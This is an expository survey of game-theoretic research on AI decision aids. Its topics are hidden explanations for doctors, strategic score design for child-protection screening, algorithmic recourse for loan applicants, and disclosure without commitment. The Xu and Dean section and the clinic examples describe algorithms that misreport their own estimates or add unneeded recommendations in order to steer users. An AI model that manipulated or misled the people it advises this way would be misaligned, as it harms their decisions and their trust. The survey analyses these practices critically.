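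This fits a finding by Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) that radiologists relied on AI more when diagnosing lung cancer than in breast imaging. Detecting lung cancer largely means spotting a nodule, while radiologists can more easily disagree about what an anomaly in a breast image means. The two tasks differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Why hiding the reasons can persuade more

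In an invented example, 20% of patients need treatment and 20% have a coincidental sign. The doctor notices 60% of signs and judges the critical place correctly 85% of the time. The AI notices every sign but judges the critical place correctly only 80% of the time. The skill condition becomes 8p + π > 5, and both the doctor and the AI meet it, with a left side of 7.4.

The doctor thinks the scan is critical evidence. She sees nothing on it, but she does see a sign in the blood test. She puts the probability that the patient needs treatment at 23%, so she decides against it. The AI recommends treatment.

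| Why the AI recommends treatment | Cases | Patients who need it |
|---|---|---|
| It found a sign on the scan that she missed | 10 | 10 |
| It found nothing on the scan and relies on the blood test | 29 | 12 |
| All disagreements | 39 | 22 |

All ten patients in the first row need treatment because they have signs in both places, and one of the two must be critical. If the AI shows its reasons, the doctor accepts its advice in these ten cases. She rejects it in the other 29, where the chance that the patient needs treatment is only 12/29, or 41%.

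If the AI hides its reasons, she has to average over both possibilities:

P(need) = (10/39 × 1) + (29/39 × 12/29) = 22/39, or about 56%

She now follows the recommendation in all 39 cases. This averaging effect is a form of pooling. She accepts recommendations she would have rejected if she had seen the reasons, because she can't distinguish them from those that would have corrected an oversight. With these numbers, a doctor follows an interpretable AI in disputes over comprehension only if her comprehension is 80% or lower, and hiding the reasons raises that limit to 90%. If the doctor noticed 40% of signs instead of 60%, the limit would rise to 95%, because an inattentive doctor has more reason to suspect that she has missed something.

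The extra persuasion makes her decisions worse. When she sees the AI's reasons, she is right in 27 of the 39 cases (the ten she accepts and the 17 patients she rightly leaves untreated), compared with 22 when she doesn't. Hiding the reasons can also lead her to a worse decision when she and the AI agree. Suppose both are against treatment, but the AI has seen a sign on the scan and dismissed it because it considers the blood test critical. She would change her mind if an interpretable AI showed her the sign, but the recommendation alone gives her no reason to look again.

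A doctor who cares only about accuracy should always want the AI's reasons, but in disagreements like these, a developer that earns a fee for each treatment would prefer to hide them.

### When users worry about looking incompetent

The conclusion about accuracy can change if the doctor cares about her reputation. In the model's second part, skilled doctors always know which place is critical, and less skilled ones judge this slightly worse than the AI does. An evaluator, such as a head of department, sees the doctor's evidence, her first and final decisions, and whatever the AI displays. Each doctor wants the evaluator to think she is skilled, and in the basic version she wants nothing else.

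Suppose an interpretable AI disagrees with a doctor about which place is critical. A skilled doctor is right to overrule it. A less skilled doctor would do better to defer, but deferring would reveal that she is less skilled, so she overrules it too. With an uninterpretable AI, even a skilled doctor follows the recommendation, because she may have missed a sign. A less skilled doctor can then follow it without revealing her lack of skill, and her patients benefit from the AI's better comprehension.

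Hiding the reasons therefore makes less skilled doctors decide better and skilled doctors decide worse. The model's main result is that hiding them improves overall accuracy if the share of skilled doctors is below some threshold. The published proof guarantees only a very low threshold, because it allows for every skilled doctor going from always right to always wrong. If a less skilled doctor's accuracy rises by Δ, the guaranteed threshold is Δ/(1 + Δ).

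The true threshold can be far higher than the formula's. Suppose 20% of patients need treatment and 10% have a coincidental sign. Doctors notice half of all signs, the AI notices all of them, and comprehension is 85% for less skilled doctors, 90% for the AI and 100% for skilled doctors. If the AI hides its reasons, less skilled doctors make about 15 more correct decisions per thousand patients, and skilled doctors make 17 fewer. The formula guarantees an overall improvement only if fewer than 1.5% of doctors are skilled, but working through the cases shows that decisions improve overall as long as fewer than about 47% are.

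Consistent with this result, DeStefano and colleagues (2022) reported that workers complied more with an uninterpretable inventory algorithm than with an interpretable one of similar accuracy, and performed better when using it. The study doesn't show that concern for reputation was the cause.

Employers can also address the problem without hiding anything from the user. If doctors could consult the AI in private, so that the evaluator saw only the final decision, less skilled doctors could use its reasons with less risk to their reputations. In the model, this improves accuracy over full exposure when coincidental signs are as common as real ones. Telling the evaluator afterwards which decisions were correct also helps, or at least does no harm, if doctors put some weight on accuracy. But if they care enough about reputation, hiding the reasons still leads to better decisions than giving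 the evaluator this feedback.

### If the user misjudges or the AI is dishonest

These results assume the doctor knows exactly how good she is. Suppose the doctor in the first example believed her comprehension was 95% when it was really 85%. She would reject an unexplained recommendation in all 39 cases and be right in only 17. If she saw the reasons, she would still accept the ten corrections of her oversights and be right in 27. Enough overconfidence therefore weakens the case for hiding the reasons, because the user rejects any recommendation that doesn't show her a specific mistake. This holds even though overconfidence makes comprehension differences less persuasive compared with attention differences, which might seem to strengthen that case.

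A user must also allow for evidence that she and the AI share. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies users who fail to do this, a mistake known as correlation neglect. For example, a physician might count a test result towards her diagnosis and then count it again when it reaches her through the AI's recommendation. An informative recommendation can never harm a user who reasons by Bayes' rule, but the paper shows that it can harm a user who neglects the overlap. When the overlap is small, even a weak AI helps her. When it is moderate, a weak AI makes her decisions worse, and only a stronger one helps. When it is high, the AI's advice never helps her, and as the AI gets stronger, the best arrangement changes directly from the human deciding alone to the AI deciding alone.

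In a related model, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) finds that some undertrust in the AI can protect users who double count evidence they share with it, because they then give that evidence less weight. Hiding the AI's reasons could make double counting more likely, since the user could not see which evidence she and the AI share. According to *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making*, the best disclosure also depends on whether users ask why they were shown a piece of information.

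The assumption that nobody sees signs that aren't there matters just as much. If the doctor and the AI could raise false alarms but never missed anything, hiding the reasons would make the recommendation less persuasive, because "I saw something you didn't" would be the weaker reason. The original result still holds if false alarms are rare enough, but the proof requires them to be very rare. For example, if 20% of patients need treatment, 10% have coincidental signs and both parties notice 60% of signs, the proof covers only false-alarm rates below about one in 5,000. The result may hold at higher rates, but we can't assume it does for image-recognition software that regularly raises false alarms.

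The AI in this model is honest in that it recommends what its own evidence supports, and the only choice is whether to show that evidence. A developer that earned fees from treatment could exploit hidden reasons further. In the first example, the doctor follows unexplained recommendations that are right 56% of the time, but she would still follow them if they were right 50% of the time. The developer could therefore have the AI recommend treatment for five more patients who don't need it, so that 22 of the 44 patients recommended for treatment would need it. If the AI had to show its genuine reasons, the doctor would reject the five added recommendations.

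If the developer can invent reasons, showing them to her may not protect her. The most persuasive invention would be a sign she had supposedly missed, since real missed signs always persuade her. She could at least check for that sign by looking at the scan again, but a false claim about which test matters would be harder for her to check.

### When the designer can overrule the user

*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) studies a designer who can also take the decision away from the user. The designer commits to an algorithm that gives one of two scores, sees the score, and then either acts on it or lets the user decide. The user has private evidence but different priorities from the designer.

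In Xu's example, the child protection service of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to score reports of maltreatment. Reports with high enough scores go forward automatically, and a social worker decides on the rest. The worker may know things the algorithm doesn't, but may also investigate too little because investigating takes effort.

Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the county assigns a loss of 3 to a missed case and 2 to an unneeded investigation, so it wants an investigation whenever the probability of maltreatment is at least 40%. The worker assigns a loss of 1 to a missed case and 2 to an unneeded investigation, so he investigates only when the probability is at least about 67%. They disagree when the probability is between 40% and 67%. The worker's own evidence correctly indicates whether there is maltreatment 80% of the time.

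Xu proves that delegation benefits the designer only if the user's private evidence could lead him to one of two beliefs, one on each side of the range where he and the designer disagree. If a report has a score of 50%, the worker's evidence will move his belief to either 80% or 20%. The county would agree with his decision in both cases, so it should delegate. If the score is 80%, his evidence will move his belief to either 94% or 50%, and at 50% he closes the case, though the county would have investigated.

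For every 100 reports scored at 80%, the county loses 40 points if it investigates them all, because 20 of the investigations are unneeded. It loses 56 points if it leaves the decisions to the worker, who misses 16 real cases and investigates 4 reports unnecessarily. Involving the worker therefore makes these decisions worse by the county's standard. Xu proves that a score with this effect exists whenever the thresholds differ and the worker's evidence is never conclusive.

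As the worker becomes better informed, the loss from delegation can rise before it falls. If his evidence were right only 60% of the time, he would investigate a report scored at 80% whatever the evidence showed, and delegation would lose the same 40 points as automatic investigation. The loss rises to 56 at 80% accuracy, then falls to 28 at 90%, where even the county would agree with closing the cases he closes.

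Xu applies this to the European Union's AI Act, whose 2021 draft required that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. Xu models that requirement as a duty to delegate every decision to a human. Oversight can mean less than that, so the result is an argument only against making a human decide every case.

### Why the best algorithm may be a less informative one

If the county could identify every case of maltreatment with certainty, it would never delegate. Xu asks what it should do when its data are limited. Suppose 40% of reports are true, and the best possible algorithm can sort them into two groups, one with a 20% risk and one with an 80% risk. The county investigates the high-risk group itself and leaves the rest to the worker.

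| Algorithm | Risk indicated by the scores | Cost to the county, per 100 reports | Cost to the worker, per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% for every report | 48 | 32 |
| Most informative | 20% or 80% | 53 | 27 |
| Best for the county | 33% or 80% | 46 | 34 |

The most informative algorithm leaves the county worse off than having no algorithm. A low score is so reassuring that even when the worker finds worrying evidence himself, his belief rises only to 50%. He therefore closes the case whatever he finds, and the county gets no benefit from what he knows.

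The county does better with an algorithm that moves some high-risk reports into the low-scoring group, so that a low score indicates a risk of one third. Worrying evidence then raises the worker's belief to two thirds, just enough for him to investigate. Only one report in seven now gets a high score, instead of one in three, but high scores are just as reliable. Xu proves that when the most informative algorithm isn't best, the best one, like the county's, is as informative as possible in one direction and less informative than it could be in the other, unless the prior falls exactly on the tipping point. Xu proves this by finding the best line on a payoff graph, as in the clinic example.

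Xu suggests that conflicting priorities may explain why people assisted by accurate algorithms often do no better than people working alone, but the propositions prove only that harmful cases exist, not that they are common. Correlation neglect can produce the same results even when the user and the designer want the same thing. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know both what users want and how they combine evidence.

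The county's policy also works only if the worker understands what a low score means. If he thought it meant a 20% risk when it meant 33%, he would close every low-scoring case, and the blurring would achieve nothing. Xu leaves it to experiments to determine whether users would notice that an algorithm is strategic and stop trusting it.

### An algorithm that learns how its user decides

A developer may be able to control a decision even when the user makes it. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, model an algorithm that can identify the ideal decision from its designer's point of view in each case and chooses its recommendations to bring it about. At first they assume that the user follows a fixed rule and doesn't consider how the algorithm arrived at its recommendation.

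In their main example, an algorithm estimates that a loan applicant has an 80% chance of repaying. The loan manager tends to underweight high probabilities, so if told 80%, he acts as if the chance were 67%. He effectively takes the square root of the odds, turning 4 to 1 into 2 to 1. The algorithm therefore tells him 94%, or odds of 16 to 1, and he makes the decision that suits an 80% chance. In another example, a judge is more lenient to women than to men with the same score. To get a decision of 0.4 for both, the algorithm recommends 0.27 for the woman and 0.64 for the man.

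The algorithm has full control over a case if some recommendation would lead the user to the decision the designer wants. It can therefore easily steer a prejudiced user as long as his decisions respond to the recommendation over a wide enough range. Control fails when he refuses to consider the decision the designer wants. If a judge never goes above 0.6 for a certain group, no recommendation will make him choose 0.8. A judge who considers only harsh sentences for murder remains controllable if the designer would never want a lenient one.

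To do this, the algorithm must learn the user's rule, and Xu and Dean show that it can do so by giving entirely truthful advice for a period. For the family of rules in the loan example, this works if applicants vary enough in the characteristics the manager looks at, and if at least two of them look identical to him but received different recommendations. Such pairs are likely because the algorithm uses more data about each applicant than he does. The proof assumes that the algorithm knows the general form of his rule, that he applies it without random variation, and that he has no private information. Real users' rules would be harder to learn, and the users harder to steer, so these results set an upper limit on how much an algorithm could control them.

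A user who notices that an algorithm is adjusting its scores to influence him can resist. Suppose a judge knowingly wants more lenient decisions than the algorithm is designed to promote. The algorithm lowers its scores to compensate, the judge works this out and raises his decisions, and the algorithm lowers its scores further. If this continues, the algorithm ends up recommending 0 for almost everyone, and its advice becomes nearly useless.

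If the algorithm and the judge anticipate each other from the start, their exchange is a version of cheap talk, as modeled by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in 1982. The algorithm can credibly tell the judge only which interval the true value lies in. Suppose the true value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the algorithm wants the decision to equal it, and the judge wants a decision 0.1 higher. The algorithm can then convey only whether the value is below or above 0.7, and the judge responds with 0.45 or 0.95. At a true value of exactly 0.7, both decisions are 0.25 away from what the algorithm wants, so it is indifferent between the two messages. If the disagreement were half as large, three intervals would be possible. If it were 0.25 or more, the algorithm could not credibly convey anything about the value.

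Steering therefore works best on people who don't suspect it. Xu and Dean warn of "accountability laundering", in which a tool presented as a decision aid secretly achieves its designer's goals while the user takes responsibility for the results. An auditor who could compare the algorithm's internal estimate of 80% with the 94% it reported would expose the practice. Xu and Dean leave open how much more influence an algorithm would gain by explaining its recommendation.

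### Who benefits when the user learns less

In all three models, the designer can gain by withholding some of what it knows from the user or by misreporting what it believes. Whether the user also gains depends on what prevents her from making a good decision.

Hiding the AI's reasons can harm but never help a doctor who wants only to be right. A doctor who wants only to look skilled is no better or worse off, because the evaluator's opinion of her stays at the average whether or not the AI gives reasons. Any gain in accuracy goes to her patients and her employer.

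In the table, the social worker's ranking of the three algorithms is exactly the reverse of the county's, so by his own standard he does worst under the one the county prefers. Whether this is a problem depends on whose priorities should prevail, and a county responsible for children's safety has a strong claim. But the same mathematics would apply to a company that blurred its scores to get doctors to prescribe more of its drug.

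For the loan manager, the answer depends on why his decisions differ from the algorithm's. If he misreads probabilities but shares the bank's aims, the inflated score helps him achieve them, and he might well agree to it if someone explained it. If he is knowingly lenient to certain applicants, the inflated score defeats his purpose. The algorithm would send the same distorted scores in both cases, and his past decisions alone might not show which kind of manager he was.

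## Theory of the explanations given to people whom an algorithm turns down

Algorithmic recourse means telling someone whom an algorithm has turned down, for a loan for example, what to change to get a better decision. *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (Olckers and Walsh, 2023) gives the example of Apple's credit card. Apple invites some rejected applicants to join a programme, Path to Apple Card, which sets each of them personal steps. One applicant had to pay off an old card debt that was in collections and cut other card debt from over $4,000 to under $670 in four months. Apple reported in January 2024 that more than 200,000 people had got the card after completing the programme.

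The physician and the social worker in the earlier examples used explanations to make decisions about other people. A loan applicant uses an explanation to decide how to spend her own time and money, and the lender then decides about her again. In this section the lender has the role of the developer, because it chooses what she learns about its rule.

### Why lenders keep their scoring rules secret

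If the lender published its rule, an applicant could work out the best step to take. Harris, Talwalkar and colleagues (2021) note in *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* that lenders guard credit-scoring formulas as trade secrets, partly because defaults might surge if applicants learned to manipulate their scores. A business can raise its score by paying off debt or by rearranging its accounts to look more profitable, but only paying off debt makes it a safer borrower.

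Competitors may also try to copy the model. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, describe how an outsider can submit many made-up applications and train a copy on the answers. Explanations make this easier because each one can reveal how the model treats a whole group of applicants.

Applicants can also share the advice they receive. Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2025), in *To Give or Not to Give?*, point out that each recommendation describes a profile just good enough for approval. If a recipient posts it on a forum, others can falsely claim to have that profile. The researchers simulated this with datasets on bar exam results, incomes and German credit. As the lender advised a larger share of rejected applicants, the share who really improved generally fell and the share who misreported rose. A lender that gains from repaid loans and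 loses from defaults would therefore often withhold advice from most applicants. The applicants were simulated and the researchers drew their costs at random, so the study shows that this incentive can arise but not how strong it is among real lenders.

Hiding the rule from applicants can also make the lender's decisions worse. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) find this in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, where applicants who can't see the current rule respond to a weighted average of past ones.

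### Recommending an action without revealing the rule

Harris and colleagues consider a lender that keeps its rule secret but recommends an action to the applicant. Before the lender trains its scoring model, neither of them knows the rule θ, but they share a prior over the possible rules. For example, both may expect late payments to count heavily. The lender commits to an explanation policy, which sets the probability of recommending each action under each possible rule. It then trains the model, learns θ and makes a recommendation. The applicant, who knows the policy, updates her beliefs about θ, acts and receives the lender's decision.

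She scores 1 for approval and −1 for rejection, minus the cost of whatever she did. The lender's payoff depends only on her action. She will follow the recommendations if they are Bayesian incentive-compatible, which means that for every action a the lender might recommend and every alternative a′,

E[u(a, θ) | lender recommends a] ≥ E[u(a′, θ) | lender recommends a]

Here u is her score and E is the average over the rules she still thinks possible. The formula means that once she has heard the recommendation and considered how the lender chose it, she doesn't expect any other action, including doing nothing, to be better for her.

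### When paying off debt is useless, decisive or unnecessary

In the simplest case, the applicant has a credit score, the lender approves everyone above some cutoff, and she doesn't know the cutoff. She can pay off debt, which raises her score at a cost c, or do nothing. Her score may be too low for paying to get her approved (L), in a middle range where she is approved only if she pays (M), or high enough that she is approved either way (H). The lender wants her to pay in all three cases.

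The lender's policy is to recommend paying whenever it is decisive, and otherwise to recommend it with probability q. If paying is decisive, it turns a −1 into a 1, so she gains 2 − c. If it is useless or unnecessary, she loses c. Writing π(M) for the prior probability that paying is decisive, she will follow the recommendation as long as her expected gains at least cover her expected losses:

π(M) × (2 − c) ≥ q × (1 − π(M)) × c

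The lender wants q to be as large as possible, so it sets

q = π(M)(2 − c) / (c(1 − π(M)))

or q = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. If the lender instead recommends doing nothing, she knows that paying can't be decisive and keeps her money.

Suppose π(M) is 0.3 and c is 1. Then q is 0.3/0.7, or 3/7. Out of 100 such applicants, the lender tells 60 to pay off debt, as in the clinic example. Debt is decisive for only 30 of these 60, so half of those who pay gain nothing by it. The other 30 come from the 70 applicants for whom debt is not decisive.

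In the model, the lender gives its advice before it decides on the application. An applicant whom it has already turned down knows more, because she knows she would not have got the loan without paying. Suppose that of the 100 applicants, 20 would have got the loan anyway and paying is useless for 50. The lender rejects the other 80, and paying is decisive for 30 of them, or 37.5%. With that figure, the formula gives q = 0.6, so the lender can still persuade 60 people to pay. The 30 wasted payments now all come from people whom the lender will reject again.

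The policy also relies on recommendations being private, as Harris and colleagues assume. They warn that someone who saw many recommendations might be able to reconstruct the rule. In the one-feature case, two might be enough. If two applicants with the same score get different advice, paying can't change the decision for either of them, because if it could, the lender would have told both to pay.

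### Better off than with what?

Harris and colleagues write that with persuasion, the lender and the applicant are "never worse off in expectation". For the applicant, that depends on what she would otherwise have been told.

| What the lender reveals | Applicants who pay, per 100 | Payments that change the decision | Average gain per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The recommendation best for the lender | 60 | 30 | 0 |
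| The rule itself | 30 | 30 | 0.3 |

The last column measures gains against doing nothing. If the lender reveals nothing, the applicant doesn't pay, because a 30% chance of gaining 2 isn't worth a cost of 1. With the recommendation, 30 people gain 1 and 30 lose 1, so the average gain is again zero. With the rule itself, only the 30 people for whom paying changes the outcome would pay, so the average gain is 0.3.

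The claim is therefore true for the applicant if the alternative is no information, but not if the alternative is full disclosure. The first part holds in general, because an applicant who understands the policy can always ignore the advice. But no recommendation can be better for her than knowing the rule, which would let her choose the best action every time. By contrast, the lender's best policy is at least as good for the lender as either alternative.

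"In expectation" matters too. Thirty of the 100 applicants end up worse off than if the lender had said nothing.

To show how valuable persuasion can be, Harris and colleagues construct cases in which the lender gets almost nothing from silence or full disclosure but almost everything it could from recommendations. In one such case, paying costs 0.2 and has a 9% chance of changing the decision. Nobody would pay with no information, and 9 in 100 applicants would pay with full disclosure. With the lender's best recommendations, 90 in 100 would pay, 81 of them for nothing. The applicants' average gain is again zero, compared with 0.162 under full disclosure.

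Harris and colleagues argue that persuasion in this setting is usually good for society, because lenders tend to want things that are good for people anyway, such as paying off debt. They accept that a decision-maker with worse aims could use the same tool. If paying off debt also benefits the applicant in other ways, such as lower interest charges, c should be the cost minus those benefits. The 81 who pay for nothing would still lose, but less than they paid.

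### More features and more actions

A real scoring rule weighs many features, and there are infinitely many possible rules. Harris and colleagues make the problem finite by grouping rules into equivalence regions. Two rules belong to the same region if switching from any action to any other changes the applicant's payoff by the same amount under both rules. In the one-feature case, "useless" and "unnecessary" form a single region, because paying makes no difference in either.

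The lender then chooses the probability of recommending each action a in each region R. With P(R) as the prior probability of the region, it maximises

Σ P(R) × P(recommend a | R) × (lender's payoff from a)

summed over all regions and actions. The incentive condition becomes a requirement that for every pair of actions a and a′,

Σ P(R) × P(recommend a | R) × (u(a, R) − u(a′, R)) ≥ 0

summed over regions. Both expressions are linear in the unknown probabilities, so this is a linear program, like the one Dughmi and Xu used for recommending products.

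The difficulty is the number of regions. Suppose each action improves one feature by a certain amount. A rule's region then depends on how much improvement in each feature would be enough for approval, and the possibilities multiply across features. With ten features and four possible improvements to each, there are over a million regions.

The lender can avoid listing every possible rule by sampling. It draws rules at random from the prior, mixes the true rule in among them, solves the linear program for this small set and follows the solution for the true rule. The number of draws needed depends on the number of actions and the accuracy the lender wants, but not on the number of features. With five actions, about 1,400 draws are enough to bring the lender within 0.1 of its best possible payoff with 95% probability. However, the incentive condition then holds only approximately. An applicant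 who follows the advice could do up to 0.1 worse on average than with another action, so the guarantee that applicants do no worse than with no information also becomes approximate.

Harris and colleagues tested their policy in a simulation based on records of 9,282 customers with home-equity credit lines. Each simulated applicant could improve one of four selected features, such as the share of payments made on time, or do nothing. A simple model trained on these features predicted repayment correctly 71% of the time. The researchers kept the 1,320 test cases it got right and calculated how many applicants would act under each disclosure policy. The best recommendations always did at least as well for the lender as revealing everything or nothing, and their advantage grew as applicants became less certain about the rule.

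No people took part, so the simulation can't show whether applicants would follow such advice. It assumes that applicants reason by Bayes' rule, that their beliefs are centred on the true decision rule, and that the lender knows what each action costs them. The researchers made up these costs. They reported only the lender's payoff, so the results don't show how many applicants would have acted on the advice and still been turned down.

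### Partial disclosure that misleads

A lender could instead disclose part of its rule, perhaps because a regulator requires it. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) study a lender that must announce a set of possible rules containing the true one, but can choose the set within limits. Unlike in Bayesian persuasion, nobody assigns probabilities to the rules. Applicants act only if doing so would get them approved under every rule in the set.

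Suppose the true cutoff is a credit score of 670 and the lender announces that it lies between 660 and 700. An applicant with a score of 650 who wants to be certain of approval will work her way up to 700, although 20 points would have been enough. Another with the same score who also wants certainty but can gain only 30 points will do nothing, although 30 points would have got him the loan. Adding rules to a given set never makes certain approval easier for qualified applicants. But Hikri and Rosenfeld caution that applicants are not necessarily worse off when a regulator allows more vagueness, because the lender will also train a different rule. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (2025) finds that when applicants have partial information and update by Bayes' rule, the gaps between groups depend on both the applicants' prior and how noisy the information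 is.

Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, ask which explanations are safe to act on. They call a response non-harmful if it leaves the person at least as well off as changing nothing, counting her costs and the model's true prediction. In their example, an insurer's model predicts a customer's risk as x², where x is a feature of hers. Her x is 5, so her predicted risk is 25. The insurer explains the model with the tangent to the curve at x = 5, a kind of straight-line approximation that many explanation methods use. According to the tangent, reducing x to 2 would lower her predicted risk by 30 points. The change would cost her the equivalent of 27 points, so she makes it. Her predicted risk falls by only 21 points, to 4, which leaves her 6 points worse off. Had she known the true curve, she would have reduced x only to 4.5, for a small net gain.

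To be safe for every customer, whatever her costs, an explanation must not exaggerate the benefit of any change that would truly lower her risk. With g for the true model, f for the simplified one and x₀ for her starting point, the condition is

f(x₀) − f(x) ≤ g(x₀) − g(x)

for every such change x. If it fails for even one, some possible set of costs would lead a customer to harm herself. Vo and colleagues also prove that if the condition holds for every change, including those that wouldn't lower her risk, the explanation is safe for everyone.

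An explanation can be true and still break this condition. Zhong and colleagues propose protecting a model by adding extra criteria to the reasons given for its decisions. If the rule rejects everyone with an income below $5,000, the lender may say that it rejected an applicant for having an income below $5,000 and being 20 or younger. Everyone who fits that description is rejected, but a competitor learns less from it. The lender could also replace the age criterion with savings below $5,000. An applicant might then save up, apply again and be surprised by a second rejection. Zhong and colleagues would attach a notice that there may be other reasons, which might make her hesitate but wouldn't tell her that saving wouldn't help.

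### Recommendations that state the result

Vo and colleagues' solution is to recommend a specific change and tell the customer truthfully what the model would predict if she made it. They assume that she then either makes the change or does nothing, whichever is better for her. Because she knows her own costs and the model's prediction with and without the change, the recommendation can't mislead her into harming herself.

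They also prove that an insurer concerned about safety never needs to give any explanation other than a recommendation. If some explanation leads a customer to make a non-harmful change, the insurer can recommend that change and she will make it. For this to work across a whole population, customers who look the same to the insurer and receive the same explanation must also respond in the same way, because one recommendation may not reproduce different responses. Vo and colleagues suggest that an insurer could meet this requirement by first asking customers about their preferences, such as whether they would rather take a driving course or install a tracking device.

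In the loan example, the lender could no longer persuade applicants if it had to state the result of paying. It would have to tell an applicant whom paying wouldn't help that she will still be rejected, and an applicant who didn't need to pay would see that she already qualifies. Only the 30 applicants for whom paying changes the decision would pay. This policy protects each applicant from loss, while Harris and colleagues' policy protects applicants on average.

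A lender can still take advantage of choosing the recommendation. Suppose approval is worth 2 to an applicant and a payment costing her 1 would be enough. If the lender recommends a larger payment that costs her 1.9 and truthfully says she will be approved, she will make it and gain 0.1 instead of 1. The definition counts this as non-harmful because it compares her only with someone who does nothing. Counterfactual explanations that give the smallest sufficient change would avoid the problem, but the theorem doesn't require the smallest change.

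In a simulation with 100 customers and an invented model, explanations based on a local curve led 49% of customers to make themselves worse off. LIME, a widely used post-hoc method that fits a straight-line model around a single case, led 95% to do so. Recommendations with stated results left nobody worse off, even when the researchers chose them at random. The last result follows from how the simulated customers behave, and the other two depend heavily on the invented model, so these percentages shouldn't be read as estimates for real products.

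Vo and colleagues also give an algorithm that trains the predictive model and the recommendation policy together. The insurer first sends out partly random recommendations and learns to predict who will follow them. It then repeatedly deploys the model and the policy, observes customers' outcomes and retrains, using its predictions of who will comply. On German credit data with simulated applicants, this gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that counts both false alarms and misses) of 0.90, compared with 0.84 to 0.86 for fixed rules for choosing counterfactuals. However, only 84% of applicants followed the jointly trained recommendations, while all of them followed the recommendations from the fixed rules.

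### When many people follow the same advice

A truthful recommendation can become false if too many people follow it. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, studies lenders and universities that can accept only a fixed share of applicants. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants for 20 loans and tells 40 of the 80 it rejects to reach this round's cutoff score. If all 40 reach exactly that score, none of them gets a loan, because the 20 people who were already above it get all the loans.

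Aiming higher helps some of them, but only by displacing others. At most 20 of the 80 can succeed, however good the advice is. Jabbari's method therefore decides whom to advise and what score each person should aim for, allowing for how the cutoff will move. In experiments on four real and two synthetic datasets, people who followed this advice were considerably more likely to succeed than those who aimed at the old cutoff. Individual targets achieved the highest success rates but required more effort from applicants, while a common target was often the better compromise at low and medium success rates. The model assumes that everyone who receives advice follows it.

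The models of Harris and colleagues and of Vo and colleagues both treat each applicant separately, so neither guarantee covers this case. A lender without a fixed number of loans can avoid the problem by keeping its cutoff unchanged.

### When the offer of recourse is itself a burden

Advice can leave applicants worse off even when it is accurate and the lender keeps its promise. Olckers and Walsh study a lender that sees a noisy score and can accept an applicant, reject him, or promise him a loan if he first completes a requirement. Completing the requirement makes him a better customer, and profitable applicants are at least as likely to complete it as unprofitable ones.

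Suppose (with invented numbers) that the lender gains 1 from a profitable customer and loses 1 on an unprofitable one. Completing the requirement adds 0.1 to the value of either. Profitable applicants complete it 80% of the time and unprofitable ones 60% of the time. If p is the probability that an applicant is profitable, accepting him outright is worth 2p − 1 to the lender, and offering recourse is worth

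p × 0.8 × 1.1 − (1 − p) × 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.42p − 0.54

The lender does best by rejecting applicants below about 38%, offering recourse to those between 38% and 79%, and accepting anyone above that. Without recourse, it would accept everyone from 50% up. Offering recourse therefore gives applicants between 38% and 50% a chance they wouldn't otherwise have, but makes those between 50% and 79% work for a loan they would have got straight away.

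Olckers and Walsh prove that this pattern holds whenever the requirement can neither make up for the loss on an unprofitable customer nor deter all such customers from completing it. They contrast it with Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's (2020) moral argument that recourse lets people make long-term plans because they can expect to put things right. That argument implies that everyone should have recourse, but in the model the lowest-scoring applicants get no offer. If the requirement is made more useful to the lender, the lender makes offers to more people, but it can also demand more from those who were already getting them.

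## Theory of commitment, verification and reputation

The clinic policy, which flags 3 in 7 patients who don't need treatment, works only because it binds the developer. The developer earns a fee for such a patient only if the software shows "clear signs", so a developer who could choose after seeing the patient's record would show "clear signs" every time.

The clinician can work this out, so she ignores the flag, as the judge would ignore a prosecutor who always claimed guilt. Changing the wording wouldn't help, because any explanation that led her to treat would soon appear on every record. Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, reach the same conclusion about a seller who describes a product once to a customer who can't check the description. Every equilibrium gives the same payoffs as what economists call babbling, where the audience ignores the messages.

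Without commitment, the developer earns nothing instead of 60 fees per 100 patients. The clinician still makes 70 correct decisions, the same number as under the developer's best policy, so in this example only the developer loses.

### Evidence the developer can withhold but not fake

Suppose instead that the software has a conclusive test result for every patient, which the developer can hide but not alter. The developer shows the results for the 30 patients who need treatment and hides the other 70. The clinician knows the developer would have shown any result that supported treatment, so she infers that patients with hidden results don't need it. She makes the right decision for all 100 patients.

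Economists call this unraveling, and it happens step by step when quality comes in degrees. Suppose a diagnostic tool is equally likely to have an accuracy of 60%, 70%, 80% or 90%, and hospitals pay more for a tool they expect to be more accurate. If no developer published its figure, hospitals would expect 75%, so developers with 80% or 90% would publish. Hospitals would then expect 65% from any developer that didn't publish, so the developer with 70% would publish too. That would leave only the 60% tool, and hospitals could infer its accuracy from the missing figure.

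Unraveling can stop early when the user makes a yes-or-no decision and the developer may be vague. In the earlier clinic variant where patients' need ranged from 0 to 1, the developer's best policy flagged everyone above 0.4. A developer that can say "need is above 0.4" only when this is true gets the same result without commitment. Giving more detail about the flagged patients wouldn't help it, since the clinician already treats them, and more detail about the rest wouldn't persuade her to treat them. Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, describe a general result by Titova and Zhang. If the sender's ranking of the user's actions doesn't depend on the facts, verifiable disclosure can match commitment only when some best policy involves no randomness and the sender wouldn't gain by revealing everything. The original clinic policy involves randomness, so it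 doesn't meet the first condition.

Arieli and Stewart study a sender that also chooses what evidence to look for. The sender runs one or more studies in private and shows whichever results it chooses, and the user doesn't know how many studies it could run. Arieli and Stewart prove that the sender can do as well as it would with full commitment if it can always run at least one study and if the user can respond to unexpected evidence in some reasonable way that leaves the sender no better off than the best policy would.

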